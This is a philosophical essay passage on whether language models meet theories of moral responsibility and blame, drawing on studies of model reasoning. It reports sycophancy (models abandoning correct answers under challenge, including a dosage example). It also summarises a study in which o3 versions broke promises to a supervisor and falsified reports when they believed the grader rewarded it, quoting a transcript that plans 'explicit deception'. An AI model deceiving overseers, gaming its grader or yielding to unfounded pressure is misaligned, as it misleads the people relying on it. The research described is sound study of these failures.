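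Requiring an understandable pattern excludes the spam filter fairly easily, since padding a fraudulent message with harmless words can get it delivered but is no reason to deliver it. The thermostat is harder to exclude. Within its narrow range, its pattern is more orderly than most people's, because a thermostat that turns the heating off at 21 degrees will also do so at 25 and 30. The gaps appear only over a wider range of reasons. The thermostat will heat an empty house, whereas someone who understood why there is no point in heating a warm room would also see that there is no point in heating an empty house.

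Requiring that some of the reasons be moral isn't enough alone either. An engineer could add a sensor that shuts the boiler down when it detects fumes next door, and the thermostat would then respond to one morally relevant fact. But it would keep heating even if the family needed the gas money for medicine. The two requirements together exclude devices much better, because a device would have to respond to moral reasons across many situations that nobody designed it for. They exclude Campbell's dog less securely, since a dog that rescues an injured companion may be responding to the companion's suffering.

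Forward-looking theorists have their own reason to care about the pattern, because a reproach can do more good when its target sees how the same reason applies in other cases, as with Jane and the kicking.

### Whether language models follow reasons

Chatbots do well in the table, and some experiments confirm that language models recognise a wide range of reasons. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models listed the considerations that a good analysis of a moral case should cover. Their lists included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on lists written by people. Considerations found only on the models' lists outnumbered those found only on the people's lists by more than two to one.

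It is harder to show that models ignore what doesn't matter. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is no more than chance variation, since about 8 per cent of verdicts changed when the models were given identical text again. But retelling the same story from a different point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24 per cent.

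The form of the question mattered about as much. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the model's standing instructions changed 22.5 per cent of the verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent. However, the changes were concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that only the other person was at fault changed far less often than verdicts that nobody was at fault.

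In one of the close cases, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's wish for a cup of caffeinated tea. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he didn't think he was, and three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. That statement is a poor reason to change one's mind about whether he should have questioned her, though a person might also find him less sympathetic after reading it.

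In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered one small model's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Compared with neutral stories, the largest drop was only 9 points, so much of the effect may come from adding any text. The models also had to answer without reasoning first. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more optimistic result on whether models can still pick out the morally relevant features of a case with distracting details.

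Fischer and Ravizza don't require people to respond to every reason, and some studies suggest that smells and noise also affect how people treat one another. But it is hard to decide how many reasons someone can miss and still count as reasons-responsive. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who sees everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. The mechanism behind his action seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard, since he recognises this reason in everyone else's case, but it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see.

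One remedy Todd and Tognazzini consider is to require that the agent can recognise the reason that is actually present. This requirement would make a general verdict on a language model less useful, because the model might recognise a reason when the person affected tells the story but miss it when someone else does. It could then be responsible for one answer and not for another.

### Giving way to unfounded criticism

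Users often challenge a chatbot without saying what is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to abandon between 10 and 80 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

Changing an answer after an empty challenge isn't always a failure. When a bookkeeper is asked "Are you sure?", the question gives her almost no information about the total, but it may prompt her to add up the column again and find a mistake. If she is responding to reasons, she should change wrong totals much more often than right ones.

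Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often small open models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones on multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 per cent of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent and abandoned 14 per cent. At these rates, if users challenged 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, the model would fix about six errors and introduce about four under the shorter limit, and fix about 22 and introduce about seven under the longer one.

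Whether challenges help overall also depends on how often the model was right at first. If *a* is the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Challenges therefore raise accuracy only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B with long replies started at 66 per cent, below its limit of 76 per cent, and gained 5.7 points. A model with the same *c* and *k* that started above 76 per cent would become less accurate.

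Making a model more stubborn does not make it more responsive to reasons. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's activations so that it no longer abandoned any right answers when it had to respond without reasoning, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Without reasoning, the model seems to have had little more than a general tendency to change its answer, which Lee could weaken but not make more selective. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, this suggests that the same model may act from different mechanisms depending on how much it can reason.

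Room to reason probably helps less when the answer is a fact the model has to remember. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took 81 trivia questions that a Qwen model still got wrong after a user asked it to answer again. Repeating the request fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording, but supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers into wrong ones. The models mostly followed the user's answer, whether or not it was true.

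Results for step-by-step reasoning are similarly mixed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that it protects right answers more than wrong ones, though models still give up some right answers. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), reasoning made three models less likely to switch from a right answer to an uncertain one when a user stated a false belief. Its effect on whether they adopted the false belief varied by model.

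Disagreement from a reliable critic can itself be a reason to change one's mind. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a town, then told them another, fictitious model's answer and its stated accuracy. The models were more likely to switch when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, as they should be, but they gave opposing advice too much weight.

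Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. The main model that Kumaran and colleagues studied lowered its confidence by an average of about 2.6 times the correct amount when they hid its first answer. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37 per cent and it would switch. The model switched much less often when it could see its first answer, although seeing an earlier answer isn't a reason to think it is right.

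Most of these models were small or are now old, and the best current chatbots may do better. Still, the failure matters for blame. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot that gives in to every reproach for the maximum dose of a painkiller. It gives the right figure, but she remembers a higher one and tells it off, so it apologises and gives her the higher figure. This chatbot could not be more blame-sensitive, and it would correct a real mistake just as quickly, but its answer depends on whether the nurse is annoyed rather than on which dose is safe.

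On a theory that requires only blame-sensitivity, the chatbot would be a fit target for blame as long as its users were right often enough for their blame to improve it. It could then stop being a fit target just because less knowledgeable people started using it. Requiring reasons-responsiveness avoids this odd result, since the chatbot isn't reasons-responsive no matter who uses it.

### Owning the mechanism

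Models can also recognise a reason and not act on it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models judged patients' responsibility for behaviour such as smoking and drinking much as people did, but refused to act on those judgements in healthcare decisions. This may not be a failure of reactivity, because someone can think both that a smoker is responsible for smoking and that he should get the same treatment as anyone else. The model that endorsed the shipping charter and then chose profit is a better example of such a failure. But weak reactivity requires only one success, and that model followed the charter in some cases.

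The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own is more of an obstacle. Fischer and Ravizza think people come to own their mechanisms over time, by learning to see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world and as fair targets of other people's reactions. Parents encourage this when they treat a child as answerable. A chatbot can say that a mistake was its own fault, but developers can train it to say so whether or not it sees itself that way.

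That a company designed the chatbot doesn't settle whether it can be responsible. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the philosopher Derk Pereboom discusses Fischer's view of Plum, a man whom others have deliberately caused to act as he does. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if they did this only by designing him at the start of his life, but not if they are directly manipulating him now. Training a model before its release resembles designing Plum, while strengthening a pattern in its activations during a conversation, as Anthropic's researchers did with one representing the Golden Gate Bridge, resembles manipulating him directly.

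### Choice and control

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would reject the whole comparison. A language model calculates probabilities for possible next pieces of text and often selects one partly at random. Keshet argues that this isn't choosing, and that the model's outputs are neither guided by reasons nor owned as commitments.

The philosopher Christian List is more willing to describe AI systems as making choices. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that something has free will if it acts on goals and something like beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does. Control requires that its intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member who raises her hand to vote yes wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. List thinks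 this is compatible with a complete mechanical description of what produces the action, since scientists could in principle describe the committee member's brain that way too.

List's account still excludes thermostats and chess computers. People can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, but they can explain what it does just as well without mentioning wants. List attributes free will only where treating something as an agent that makes choices gives a clearly better explanation. This helps with the earlier problem of the temperature sensor, because saying that a thermostat recognises reasons also adds nothing to the explanation. For a sufficiently complex AI system, though, a purely mechanical explanation may not be practical.

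List nevertheless denies that free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have goals, alternatives and control, but he thinks responsibility also requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral cognition that animals largely lack. AI systems with free will might eventually become candidates for responsibility if they acquired that capacity. Fischer and Ravizza set a weaker condition, that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral. Todd and Tognazzini show how weak this condition could be with another version of Tony, who does not recognise pain as a reason for anything but does recognise every other kind of reason, including broken promises.

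## Moral sensitivity

A forward-looking theorist who wants to exempt Tony from blame can require that anyone or anything blamed have moral sensitivity, also called normative competence, the ability to notice moral considerations and be moved by them. This requirement would probably also exclude the spam filter and Campbell's dog. It suits a forward-looking theory because blame might improve moral sensitivity.

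### The dictator's son

Susan Wolf's best-known example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo spends his childhood at his father's side and comes to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured and killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person. According to a theory popular among compatibilists when Wolf was writing, he is responsible because his actions express his deepest values.

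Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, thought that JoJo still lacks the ability to tell right from wrong. Given his upbringing, he could hardly have avoided his mistaken values. Wolf called this ability sanity, after the legal test. Her condition requires only that people can recognise and appreciate what matters, not that they created their own characters, which nobody does. She likewise considered many Nazis and slaveholders less than fully responsible.

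Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, checked whether other people agree about JoJo. They asked students to rate his blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Students who read only that he was a cruel dictator gave him an average of 5.8. Those who also read about his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world gave him 4.77. The upbringing lowered the rating but didn't excuse him. When Faraci and Shoemaker had taught the case, their students found it very hard to believe that anyone could fail to see that torture is wrong, which may be why the rating didn't fall further.

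R. Jay Wallace arrived at a similar condition by thinking about fairness. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), he argued that to hold someone responsible is to hold him to a demand, and that this is unfair unless the person has the general power to grasp the moral reasons behind the demand and to control his behaviour accordingly. A person can have that power without using it. For example, a man who lies to his wife to avoid an argument usually understands why lying to her is wrong.

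Neither argument mentions the effects of blame, so a forward-looking theorist who adopts the condition needs another reason for it. Manuel Vargas has one.

### The agency cultivation model

Vargas's agency cultivation model justifies praise and blame by their role in cultivating a valuable kind of agency, in which people recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Better behaviour alone isn't enough. This agency develops from outside pressure. A girl at first shares her sweets because her mother will be cross if she doesn't, but in time she adopts the norm as her own and shares them even when nobody would know. Vargas thinks it makes sense to demand this kind of agency only of creatures that can regulate their conduct by moral considerations.

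Vargas's test for responsible agency first requires ordinary abilities, such as having beliefs, forming plans and carrying them out. The agent must also be able to detect the relevant type of moral consideration in the circumstances and govern itself by it. Someone who fails to do so once may still have this capacity, so Vargas asks whether they would succeed in a suitable proportion of relevantly similar situations.

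Suppose a man on a bus is reading the football results and doesn't notice a woman on crutches standing next to him. On a hundred similar journeys, the results would sometimes be duller or the bus would brake harder. If he would notice her on 70 of them, and on 60 would give up his seat because he had noticed, he probably had the capacity to notice her and give up his seat this time. If he would never notice, because nobody has taught him what crutches are for, he lacked that capacity.

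Vargas does not specify what proportion of similar situations is suitable or which situations count as similar. Both depend on which standard would best foster moral sensitivity if people used it. Requiring success every time would be too strict, like Fischer and Ravizza's strong responsiveness, and requiring only one success would be too lenient, like their weak responsiveness.

Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility* that, for Vargas, this capacity can also vary with the setting, so the same person may be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a stereotype about someone's group causes stress and impairs her performance. If a setting dulls her sensitivity badly enough, Vargas holds that she isn't a responsible agent in that setting, rather than that she is one with an excuse.

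According to a 2020 critique of the agency cultivation model, the test is circular. A teacher wants to know whether a rowdy boy could have responded to the reasons for not disrupting the class. She has to decide which situations are similar enough to count, and Vargas advises doing so by asking whether a policy of blaming boys like him does any good. If it does, the boy had the capacity, and she has no need to imagine what he would have done in other situations.

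Vargas could reply that the teacher should look for moral sensitivity in the boys, not just quiet. The value of that reply depends on how much moral sensitivity differs from a settled habit of behaving well.

### Dogs, psychopaths and the very wise

Jefferson shares Vargas's aim but makes it part of her definition of a responsible agent, which is anyone whose moral agency can develop or be sustained through being held responsible. She can use this definition to answer Campbell's dog example. People who scold a dog want it to behave differently and don't expect it to understand why stealing is wrong, so the dog doesn't qualify as a responsible agent, however well the scolding works.

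Jefferson's condition also exempts some people. Some philosophers think that psychopaths cannot grasp moral demands. If so, she says, they are "morally colour blind" and to that extent not morally responsible. Other people could still call them cruel and deter them with threats, but would have no reason to expect them to admit that they had done wrong. She adds that the evidence about psychopaths is open to dispute.

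At the other extreme, Jefferson considers someone so wise that she could learn nothing more from blame. Jefferson's definition implies that this person is not responsible, which seems backwards. But Jefferson doubts that such a person exists, because anyone who does something wrong that she could have avoided still has some wisdom or self-control to gain, and other people's reactions can help her gain it.

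Jefferson's answer about the dog relies on the word "understand". Vargas asks for less than that.

### Detecting without understanding

Vargas wants his theory to cover people who act well without thinking much about it. Someone can detect a moral consideration through "a nagging feeling" or a vague suspicion. She doesn't have to be conscious of detecting it, be able to explain it, or think of it as moral. One of his examples is noticing that a quiet friend needs consoling.

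The 2020 critique argues that this readmits most of the creatures Vargas meant to exclude. Toddlers of 18 to 30 months offer hugs and toys to people in distress, chimpanzees soothe friends who have lost a fight, and even rats free trapped companions. If a feeling is enough to detect a moral consideration, all of them detect some. The critic concludes that Vargas draws the line in the same place as the traditional moral influence theory and has only renamed that theory.

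The argument also concerns what it means to be moved by a moral consideration. A politician who goes to church only to win religious votes has an external motive, because he would stop if it won him no votes. People have an intrinsic motive if they would comply with a norm even with nothing to gain. Vargas describes moral development largely as a change from external motives to intrinsic ones. The critic uses two invented life stories to show that this change can happen without any understanding.

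John grows up in a religious society that condemns homosexuality. As a teenager he thinks of hell and rejection whenever he desires another man. The fear fades, but he is left with a strong aversion and a firm belief that homosexuality is wrong. When people ask him why, he can only say that it just is.

Fred grows up in a liberal society that condemns racism. When he behaves cruelly to people of other races, his parents confiscate his tablet and his friends aren't allowed to play with him. After some years he no longer thinks about the punishments, but he hates his own racist impulses and tries to suppress them. When asked why people of every race deserve equal treatment, he says they just do.

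Vargas can deny that John has become more sensitive to moral considerations, because there is nothing wrong with homosexuality for him to detect. Fred's belief is true, so Vargas seems to have to say that blame has improved his moral agency. Yet both men absorbed their neighbours' views by the same process, and Fred, whom the critic calls a "moral drifter", would probably have turned out like John if he had been born in John's town.

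One part of this critique is weaker than it seems, because Vargas's test applies to one type of consideration at a time. A dog that is upset by a companion's pain may be able to detect pain, but that doesn't show that it can detect theft. Even on the most generous reading of "detect", Campbell's dog is still exempt from blame for taking the chops. It might be a fit target of blame when it bites another dog too hard. That would extend blame further than Vargas wanted, but not nearly as far as Campbell's example seemed to.

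Vargas also requires that people be moved *because* they detect the consideration, and Fred may not be. He is averse to a forbidden kind of thought, and may hardly be considering the person he might hurt. We could test this by seeing how he reacts when a colleague mocks a waiter's accent, assuming nobody ever punished Fred for mocking accents. If he winces, he has learned more from his punishments than the critic acknowledges.

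### A thin capacity or a demanding one

Vargas could exclude Fred by requiring more reflection. Ronald Dworkin thought that moral agents examine each of their convictions against their other convictions, the facts and logic. No rat or toddler does this, but many adults seldom do it either, and people routinely blame those adults.

Blame may not improve moral sensitivity if that sensitivity requires people to examine their convictions. A man whose wife shouts at him for forgetting their anniversary may remember it next year without having examined his. So a forward-looking theorist faces a dilemma. Requiring only a minimal capacity for moral sensitivity would make toddlers and rats appropriate targets of blame, while requiring a more demanding one would exclude many adults. And if blame doesn't improve the more demanding capacity, the theorist can no longer justify blaming the remaining adults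 by saying that it does.

Jefferson's remark about dogs suggests a standard in between. In a modest sense, someone understands why an act is wrong if she can see the point of a complaint about it and apply that point elsewhere. Little Jane meets this standard, even without a consistent moral outlook, once she sees that pushing someone off a swing is wrong for the same reason as kicking. Blame could plausibly improve this capacity, because reproaching someone often involves pointing out something they overlooked. On present evidence, the standard excludes dogs and rats, and probably most two-year-olds. Whether Fred meets it would depend on how he understands the waiter.

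Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit offer another reply to the objection, and Holroyd defends a version of it. They think that responding to reasons includes the ability to become sensitive to reasons one now misses, much as an immune system can learn to fight a new disease. Other people help us develop this sensitivity. A manager who expects her staff to ask why she cut someone's hours will think harder about whether the cut is fair. On this view, a theorist can blame thoughtless adults without requiring as much reflection as Dworkin does, and can still exclude rats, which can't anticipate having to justify themselves.

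The difficulty is that an audience made Fred and John what they are. Holroyd accepts that someone's real audience may be uncritical, and considers widening it to include people he is unlikely ever to meet, such as groups with new moral insights. John would then count as able to learn that he is wrong about homosexuality, but it is hard to see how people he never meets would teach him that.

### Right answers and moral competence

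Unlike dogs, language models can explain at length why an act would be wrong, but many researchers doubt that this shows much. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* in which the philosopher Joshua May, researchers from Google DeepMind and others distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which summarises the same paper, says that a model without this competence presents a "facsimile problem", because it may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

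May and his co-authors point out that models have in effect memorised the standard test questions and the commentary on them. They recommend questions that are new to the models, such as their own example involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers to vary each question in ways that matter and ways that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable if it keeps a surprise party secret, but not because it is Tuesday. Varying questions like this is close to Vargas's test across similar situations. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

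Most existing tests were not designed this way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise them for mainly checking whether models match human judgements. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, add that the test cases often highlight the morally important features, which leaves less for the model to identify itself. They score five abilities separately, including weighing the features of a case and recognising when more information is needed.

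Poor scores can also be misleading. MoReBench is a set of dilemmas with marking criteria written by philosophers. Thirteen models averaged only about 71 out of 100 on its 500 public cases. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* attributes much of the shortfall to the marking. The benchmark's own rules say a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, but 44 per cent of the criteria were too specific. Rewriting those raised the average to about 89, and small models did nearly as well as large ones. The higher figure should be treated with some caution, since language models proposed and reviewed the new wording. It also doesn't show whether the models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

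*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which examined how 13 models justified their choices in moral dilemmas, is less favourable. It suggests that the models learned in training to talk like mature moral reasoners, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". Some gave sophisticated justifications for crude choices, and all of them reasoned far more uniformly across dilemmas than people do.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can identify moral categories from a model's activations, so moral distinctions affect more than its choice of words. The same review mentions models that changed their moral justifications to suit the asker's apparent identity.

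None of this proves that models lack the capacity. People also rationalise and tell others what they want to hear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that humans wouldn't meet either. Fred can't justify his opposition to racism at all. But if he doesn't understand why racism is wrong, neither does a model that only recites a good justification.

### Moral considerations and approval

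A model that seeks only to please its grader will behave just like a conscientious model as long as the grader rewards good conduct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model had behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate an example.

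Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

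In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late version recalls that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure. It decides that its work is probably graded on whether the code passes its tests, calls its plan "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and goes ahead. By Vargas's test, the late version detected the moral consideration but failed to govern itself by it.

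The result also shows why counting successes across similar situations isn't enough. The late version kept its promise 13 per cent of the time under one belief and 91 per cent under the other. If the two beliefs came up equally often, it would keep its promise 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if it tossed a coin, and the early version would do so 68 per cent of the time. These averages hide the late version's main problem, which is that whether it keeps its word depends mostly on what the grader likes. A test for moral sensitivity has to keep the promise the same and vary the approval, as Højmark and colleagues did, and also keep the approval the same and vary the moral stakes.

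Blame is a kind of disapproval, so anything that cares only about approval will respond to it very well. If users' reproaches mattered to the late version as much as the grader's scores, it would be an ideal target under the traditional moral influence theory. Under the agency cultivation model it would be a poor target, unless blame could make it care about the promise itself. Vargas thinks that children make this change, starting with approval and ending with norms of their own. The model in the o3 run changed in the opposite direction, growing more sensitive to its grader as training continued. The comparison with children is rough, though, because the run rewarded capability and nobody was trying to teach the model why promises matter.

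Højmark and colleagues tested unfinished versions of o3, mostly on coding tasks. They limit their conclusions to the situations they tested, and suggest that a model might think about graders when a task resembles its training but not in ordinary chat. That fits Vargas's view that responsible agency varies with the setting. A chatbot might be sensitive to moral considerations when a user asks how to comfort a grieving friend, but not when it has to get a program to pass its tests.

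### Whether moral understanding requires feeling

If a later model kept its promises whatever it believed about its grader, some people would still say that it has no moral sensitivity, because it doesn't care about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A theorist who uses moral sensitivity to decide who is responsible can't define it in terms of responsibility, but can reasonably require concern for others.

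Vargas describes psychopaths as lacking empathy and guilt, and as unable to tell moral rules from conventions. To them, a ban on torturing babies is much like the limit on how many players a football team may field. If they miss the difference because they feel nothing for the victims, then moral understanding in humans may depend on feeling.

Even if some moral understanding depends on minding about wrongs, it doesn't follow that all of it does. A language model learns from text by people who mind about torture, and it can readily explain why torturing a baby is worse than fielding a twelfth player. It may be like a colour-blind electrician who identifies wires by their labels and does the job well until he opens a box with no labels. Tests with unfamiliar cases could show whether a model has a similar weakness.

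Vargas's own account doesn't require feeling. It covers both people who act on a hunch and reasoners like Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. Vargas also says that people can detect a moral consideration unconsciously. But he was writing about human beings, who are conscious of many other things. A woman who senses, without realising it, that her friend is upset has been upset herself and may be drawing on that experience.

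In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes judging artificial moral agents by ten functional criteria, including sensitivity to context, because the internal states of language models are opaque. Someone who thinks morality requires feeling will reply that a system could meet all ten and still not care what happens to anybody.

A forward-looking theorist has less reason than a believer in desert to make consciousness a separate condition. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer from blame needs a target that can suffer. On a forward-looking theory, the suffering is a drawback. If a system can take in a complaint, see what else it applies to and act on it when nobody is checking, then blaming it does the good that Vargas and Jefferson want blame to do, whether or not it feels anything. The theorist might still prefer targets that feel concern because they are more dependable,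 as a nurse who cares about her patients will check on them when the chart doesn't require it. But then the theorist's requirement is dependability, which researchers can test for without first settling whether a machine is conscious.

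## Taking part in giving and asking for reasons

A system can be dependable without being answerable to anyone. Suppose a tenant whose boiler has been broken for a week tells her landlord, "You said it would be working by Monday." He might reply that he said Thursday, that the plumber had an accident, or that he forgot and is sorry. Each answer changes what she can fairly expect of him next. She can swear at the boiler, but it can't deny anything, offer an excuse or promise to do better. Some philosophers think this difference determines who can fittingly be blamed. On their view, people address blame to participants in a reason-giving practice, who make claims on one another, ask for justifications and answer for what they did.

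The condition suits a forward-looking theory, because a target that can answer back can correct a mistaken reproach.

### Parrots and speakers

Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, contrasts speakers with things that only respond reliably. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, and a trained parrot says "That's red" when it sees something red. Both sort their surroundings into kinds, as does a lump of iron, which rusts in some places and not others. It doesn't help much to say that a speaker is aware of the colour and the parrot isn't, because that only names the difference.

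Brandom takes his explanation from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. A child who understands "red" knows that a scarlet ball is red, that a red ball is coloured, and that a ball that is red all over isn't green. She may not be able to state these rules, but she can tell good inferences from bad ones. The parrot draws no such inferences, so its words mean something only to its listeners. So nobody can have just one concept, because understanding "red" includes knowing how it relates to "scarlet", "coloured" and "green".

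*Making It Explicit* (1994), in which Brandom developed this idea, treats a claim as a commitment. If a landlord says that the boiler works, he is committed to there being hot water upstairs, and the tenant can ask what entitles him to make the claim. If the tap runs cold, he has to withdraw the claim or explain why the water is cold.

This rightly excludes the spam filter. Its count for the word "invoice" affects where a message goes, but the filter can't treat the count as supporting one claim or ruling out another. Chatbots, however, are good at the inferences that the parrot can't make, so if they fall short, it must be because they don't undertake commitments, as Keshet maintains. The contrast also isn't specific to morality. Tony, who can't see pain as a reason for anything, might describe colours and boilers perfectly well, so a theory of blame has to add something about moral claims.

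### Blame as address

In 1987 Gary Watson described resentment and indignation as forms of moral address, which make sense only towards someone who can understand them. Macnamara's *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* sets out the argument that Watson shares with Stephen Darwall and David Shoemaker. On this argument, to be a responsible agent is to be eligible for blame, and blame is a message meant for the wrongdoer in particular. Similarly, if a mother orders her children to clean their rooms and their grandmother overhears and does it herself, the mother hasn't got the response she wanted. Someone is eligible to receive such a message only if they can give the response it is meant to get, just as someone can be a groom only if they can make a promise. Blame is meant to get a sincere admission of fault, which typically means feeling guilty and then apologising or making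 amends. A responsible agent must therefore be capable of moral guilt.

T. M. Scanlon objects that resentment is often private, and an unexpressed feeling isn't communication. Macnamara replies that a "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it is still in the owner's garage. This is a fair answer to Scanlon, but it doesn't much help a forward-looking theorist, who justifies blame by its effects, because the sign can't deter trespassers until the owner puts it up.

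The requirement of guilt matters more for machines, since it would exclude anything that feels nothing, however well it answered. Macnamara mentions a possible objection that nobody had yet made in print, that blame calls for a response that requires no moral competence. A forward-looking theorist has little reason to require feeling, and could make the milder objection that the response need not include guilt. A landlord who admits his fault and keeps his word next time has given his tenant most of what she wanted, though many people would still find his apology hollow if he felt no guilt.

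McKenna (2019), in *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, compares blame to a reply in the middle of a conversation. In his example, Leslie makes a remark about Hispanics that her friend Daphne finds racist. Daphne then doesn't invite Leslie to a lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs, though she normally would. The remark opens the exchange because it seems to express a lack of regard for other people. Leaving Leslie out is Daphne's reply, which Leslie can understand because the three usually eat together. Leslie can then respond by apologising, explaining that Daphne misheard her, or defiantly repeating the remark. Like a reply in conversation, blame goes wrong when the blamer misunderstands what the other person meant.

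McKenna thinks a blaming reply can be fitting without being justified. Blame is liable to hurt, because it disrupts the blamed person's social life, her freedom to live as she likes and her emotional stability, and something more than conversational fit has to justify that. He argues in this paper that desert can justify it, but he thinks the conversational theory doesn't need desert. A forward-looking theorist can therefore accept his description of blame and justify blame by its effects.

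### Having to answer

Smith (2012) holds in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, because nobody's height reflects a judgement about what is worth doing. "Why didn't you call?" is a request for a justification, even if the person forgot, since what people forget often reflects how much it matters to them. A person can be open to such demands in principle even if nobody is in a position to make them, and even if she doesn't remember her reasons or didn't think about them at the time.

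Shoemaker objects that some attitudes matter morally although nobody can justify them. The mother of a serial killer may go on caring about him while judging him worthless, and he thinks it would be pointless to demand her reasons. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, replies that a question can apply to someone who has no answer to it. You can scold and train a puppy that destroys your couch, but it makes no sense to ask it to justify itself. It does make sense to ask a guest who does the same, and a guest with no answer is worse off than one with a good excuse. Similarly, a man who insults people of another race while knowing that nothing supports his attitude is answerable for it, even though he has no defence.

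On this view, someone can meet the condition despite being bad at explaining themselves. Fred can't say why racism is wrong, but we can still sensibly ask him. But Smith's account implies that a chatbot isn't answerable just because it produces an answer. It would be answerable for recommending a distant hotel only if the recommendation reflected something like a judgement that the distance didn't matter.

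### Living up to expectations

If McGeer and Pettit are right that an audience makes people more sensitive to reasons, taking part in the practice helps to produce the ability it requires. Jefferson and Sifferd (2023), in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, illustrate this with a police officer who knows the rules about using force but has begun to ignore them in the heat of an arrest. For some months she wears a body camera, which makes her think about how she would justify a rough arrest to the people who might watch it. Eventually she may notice the reasons for restraint without the camera. McGeer and Pettit don't think such people behave well merely to win approval, though Gogoshin doubts that an audience can do much more than make people seek it.

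According to McGeer's *Scaffolding Agency* (2018), holding people responsible develops and maintains a real capacity in them. She rejects two other pictures of what being responsible is. One compares it to being fashionable. White knee-socks become fashionable if the right people approve of them, and those people can't all be mistaken. The other compares it to being red. People pick out red things by how they look, but the surface property that makes them look red is there anyway, and everyone could be wrong about a particular object in odd lighting.

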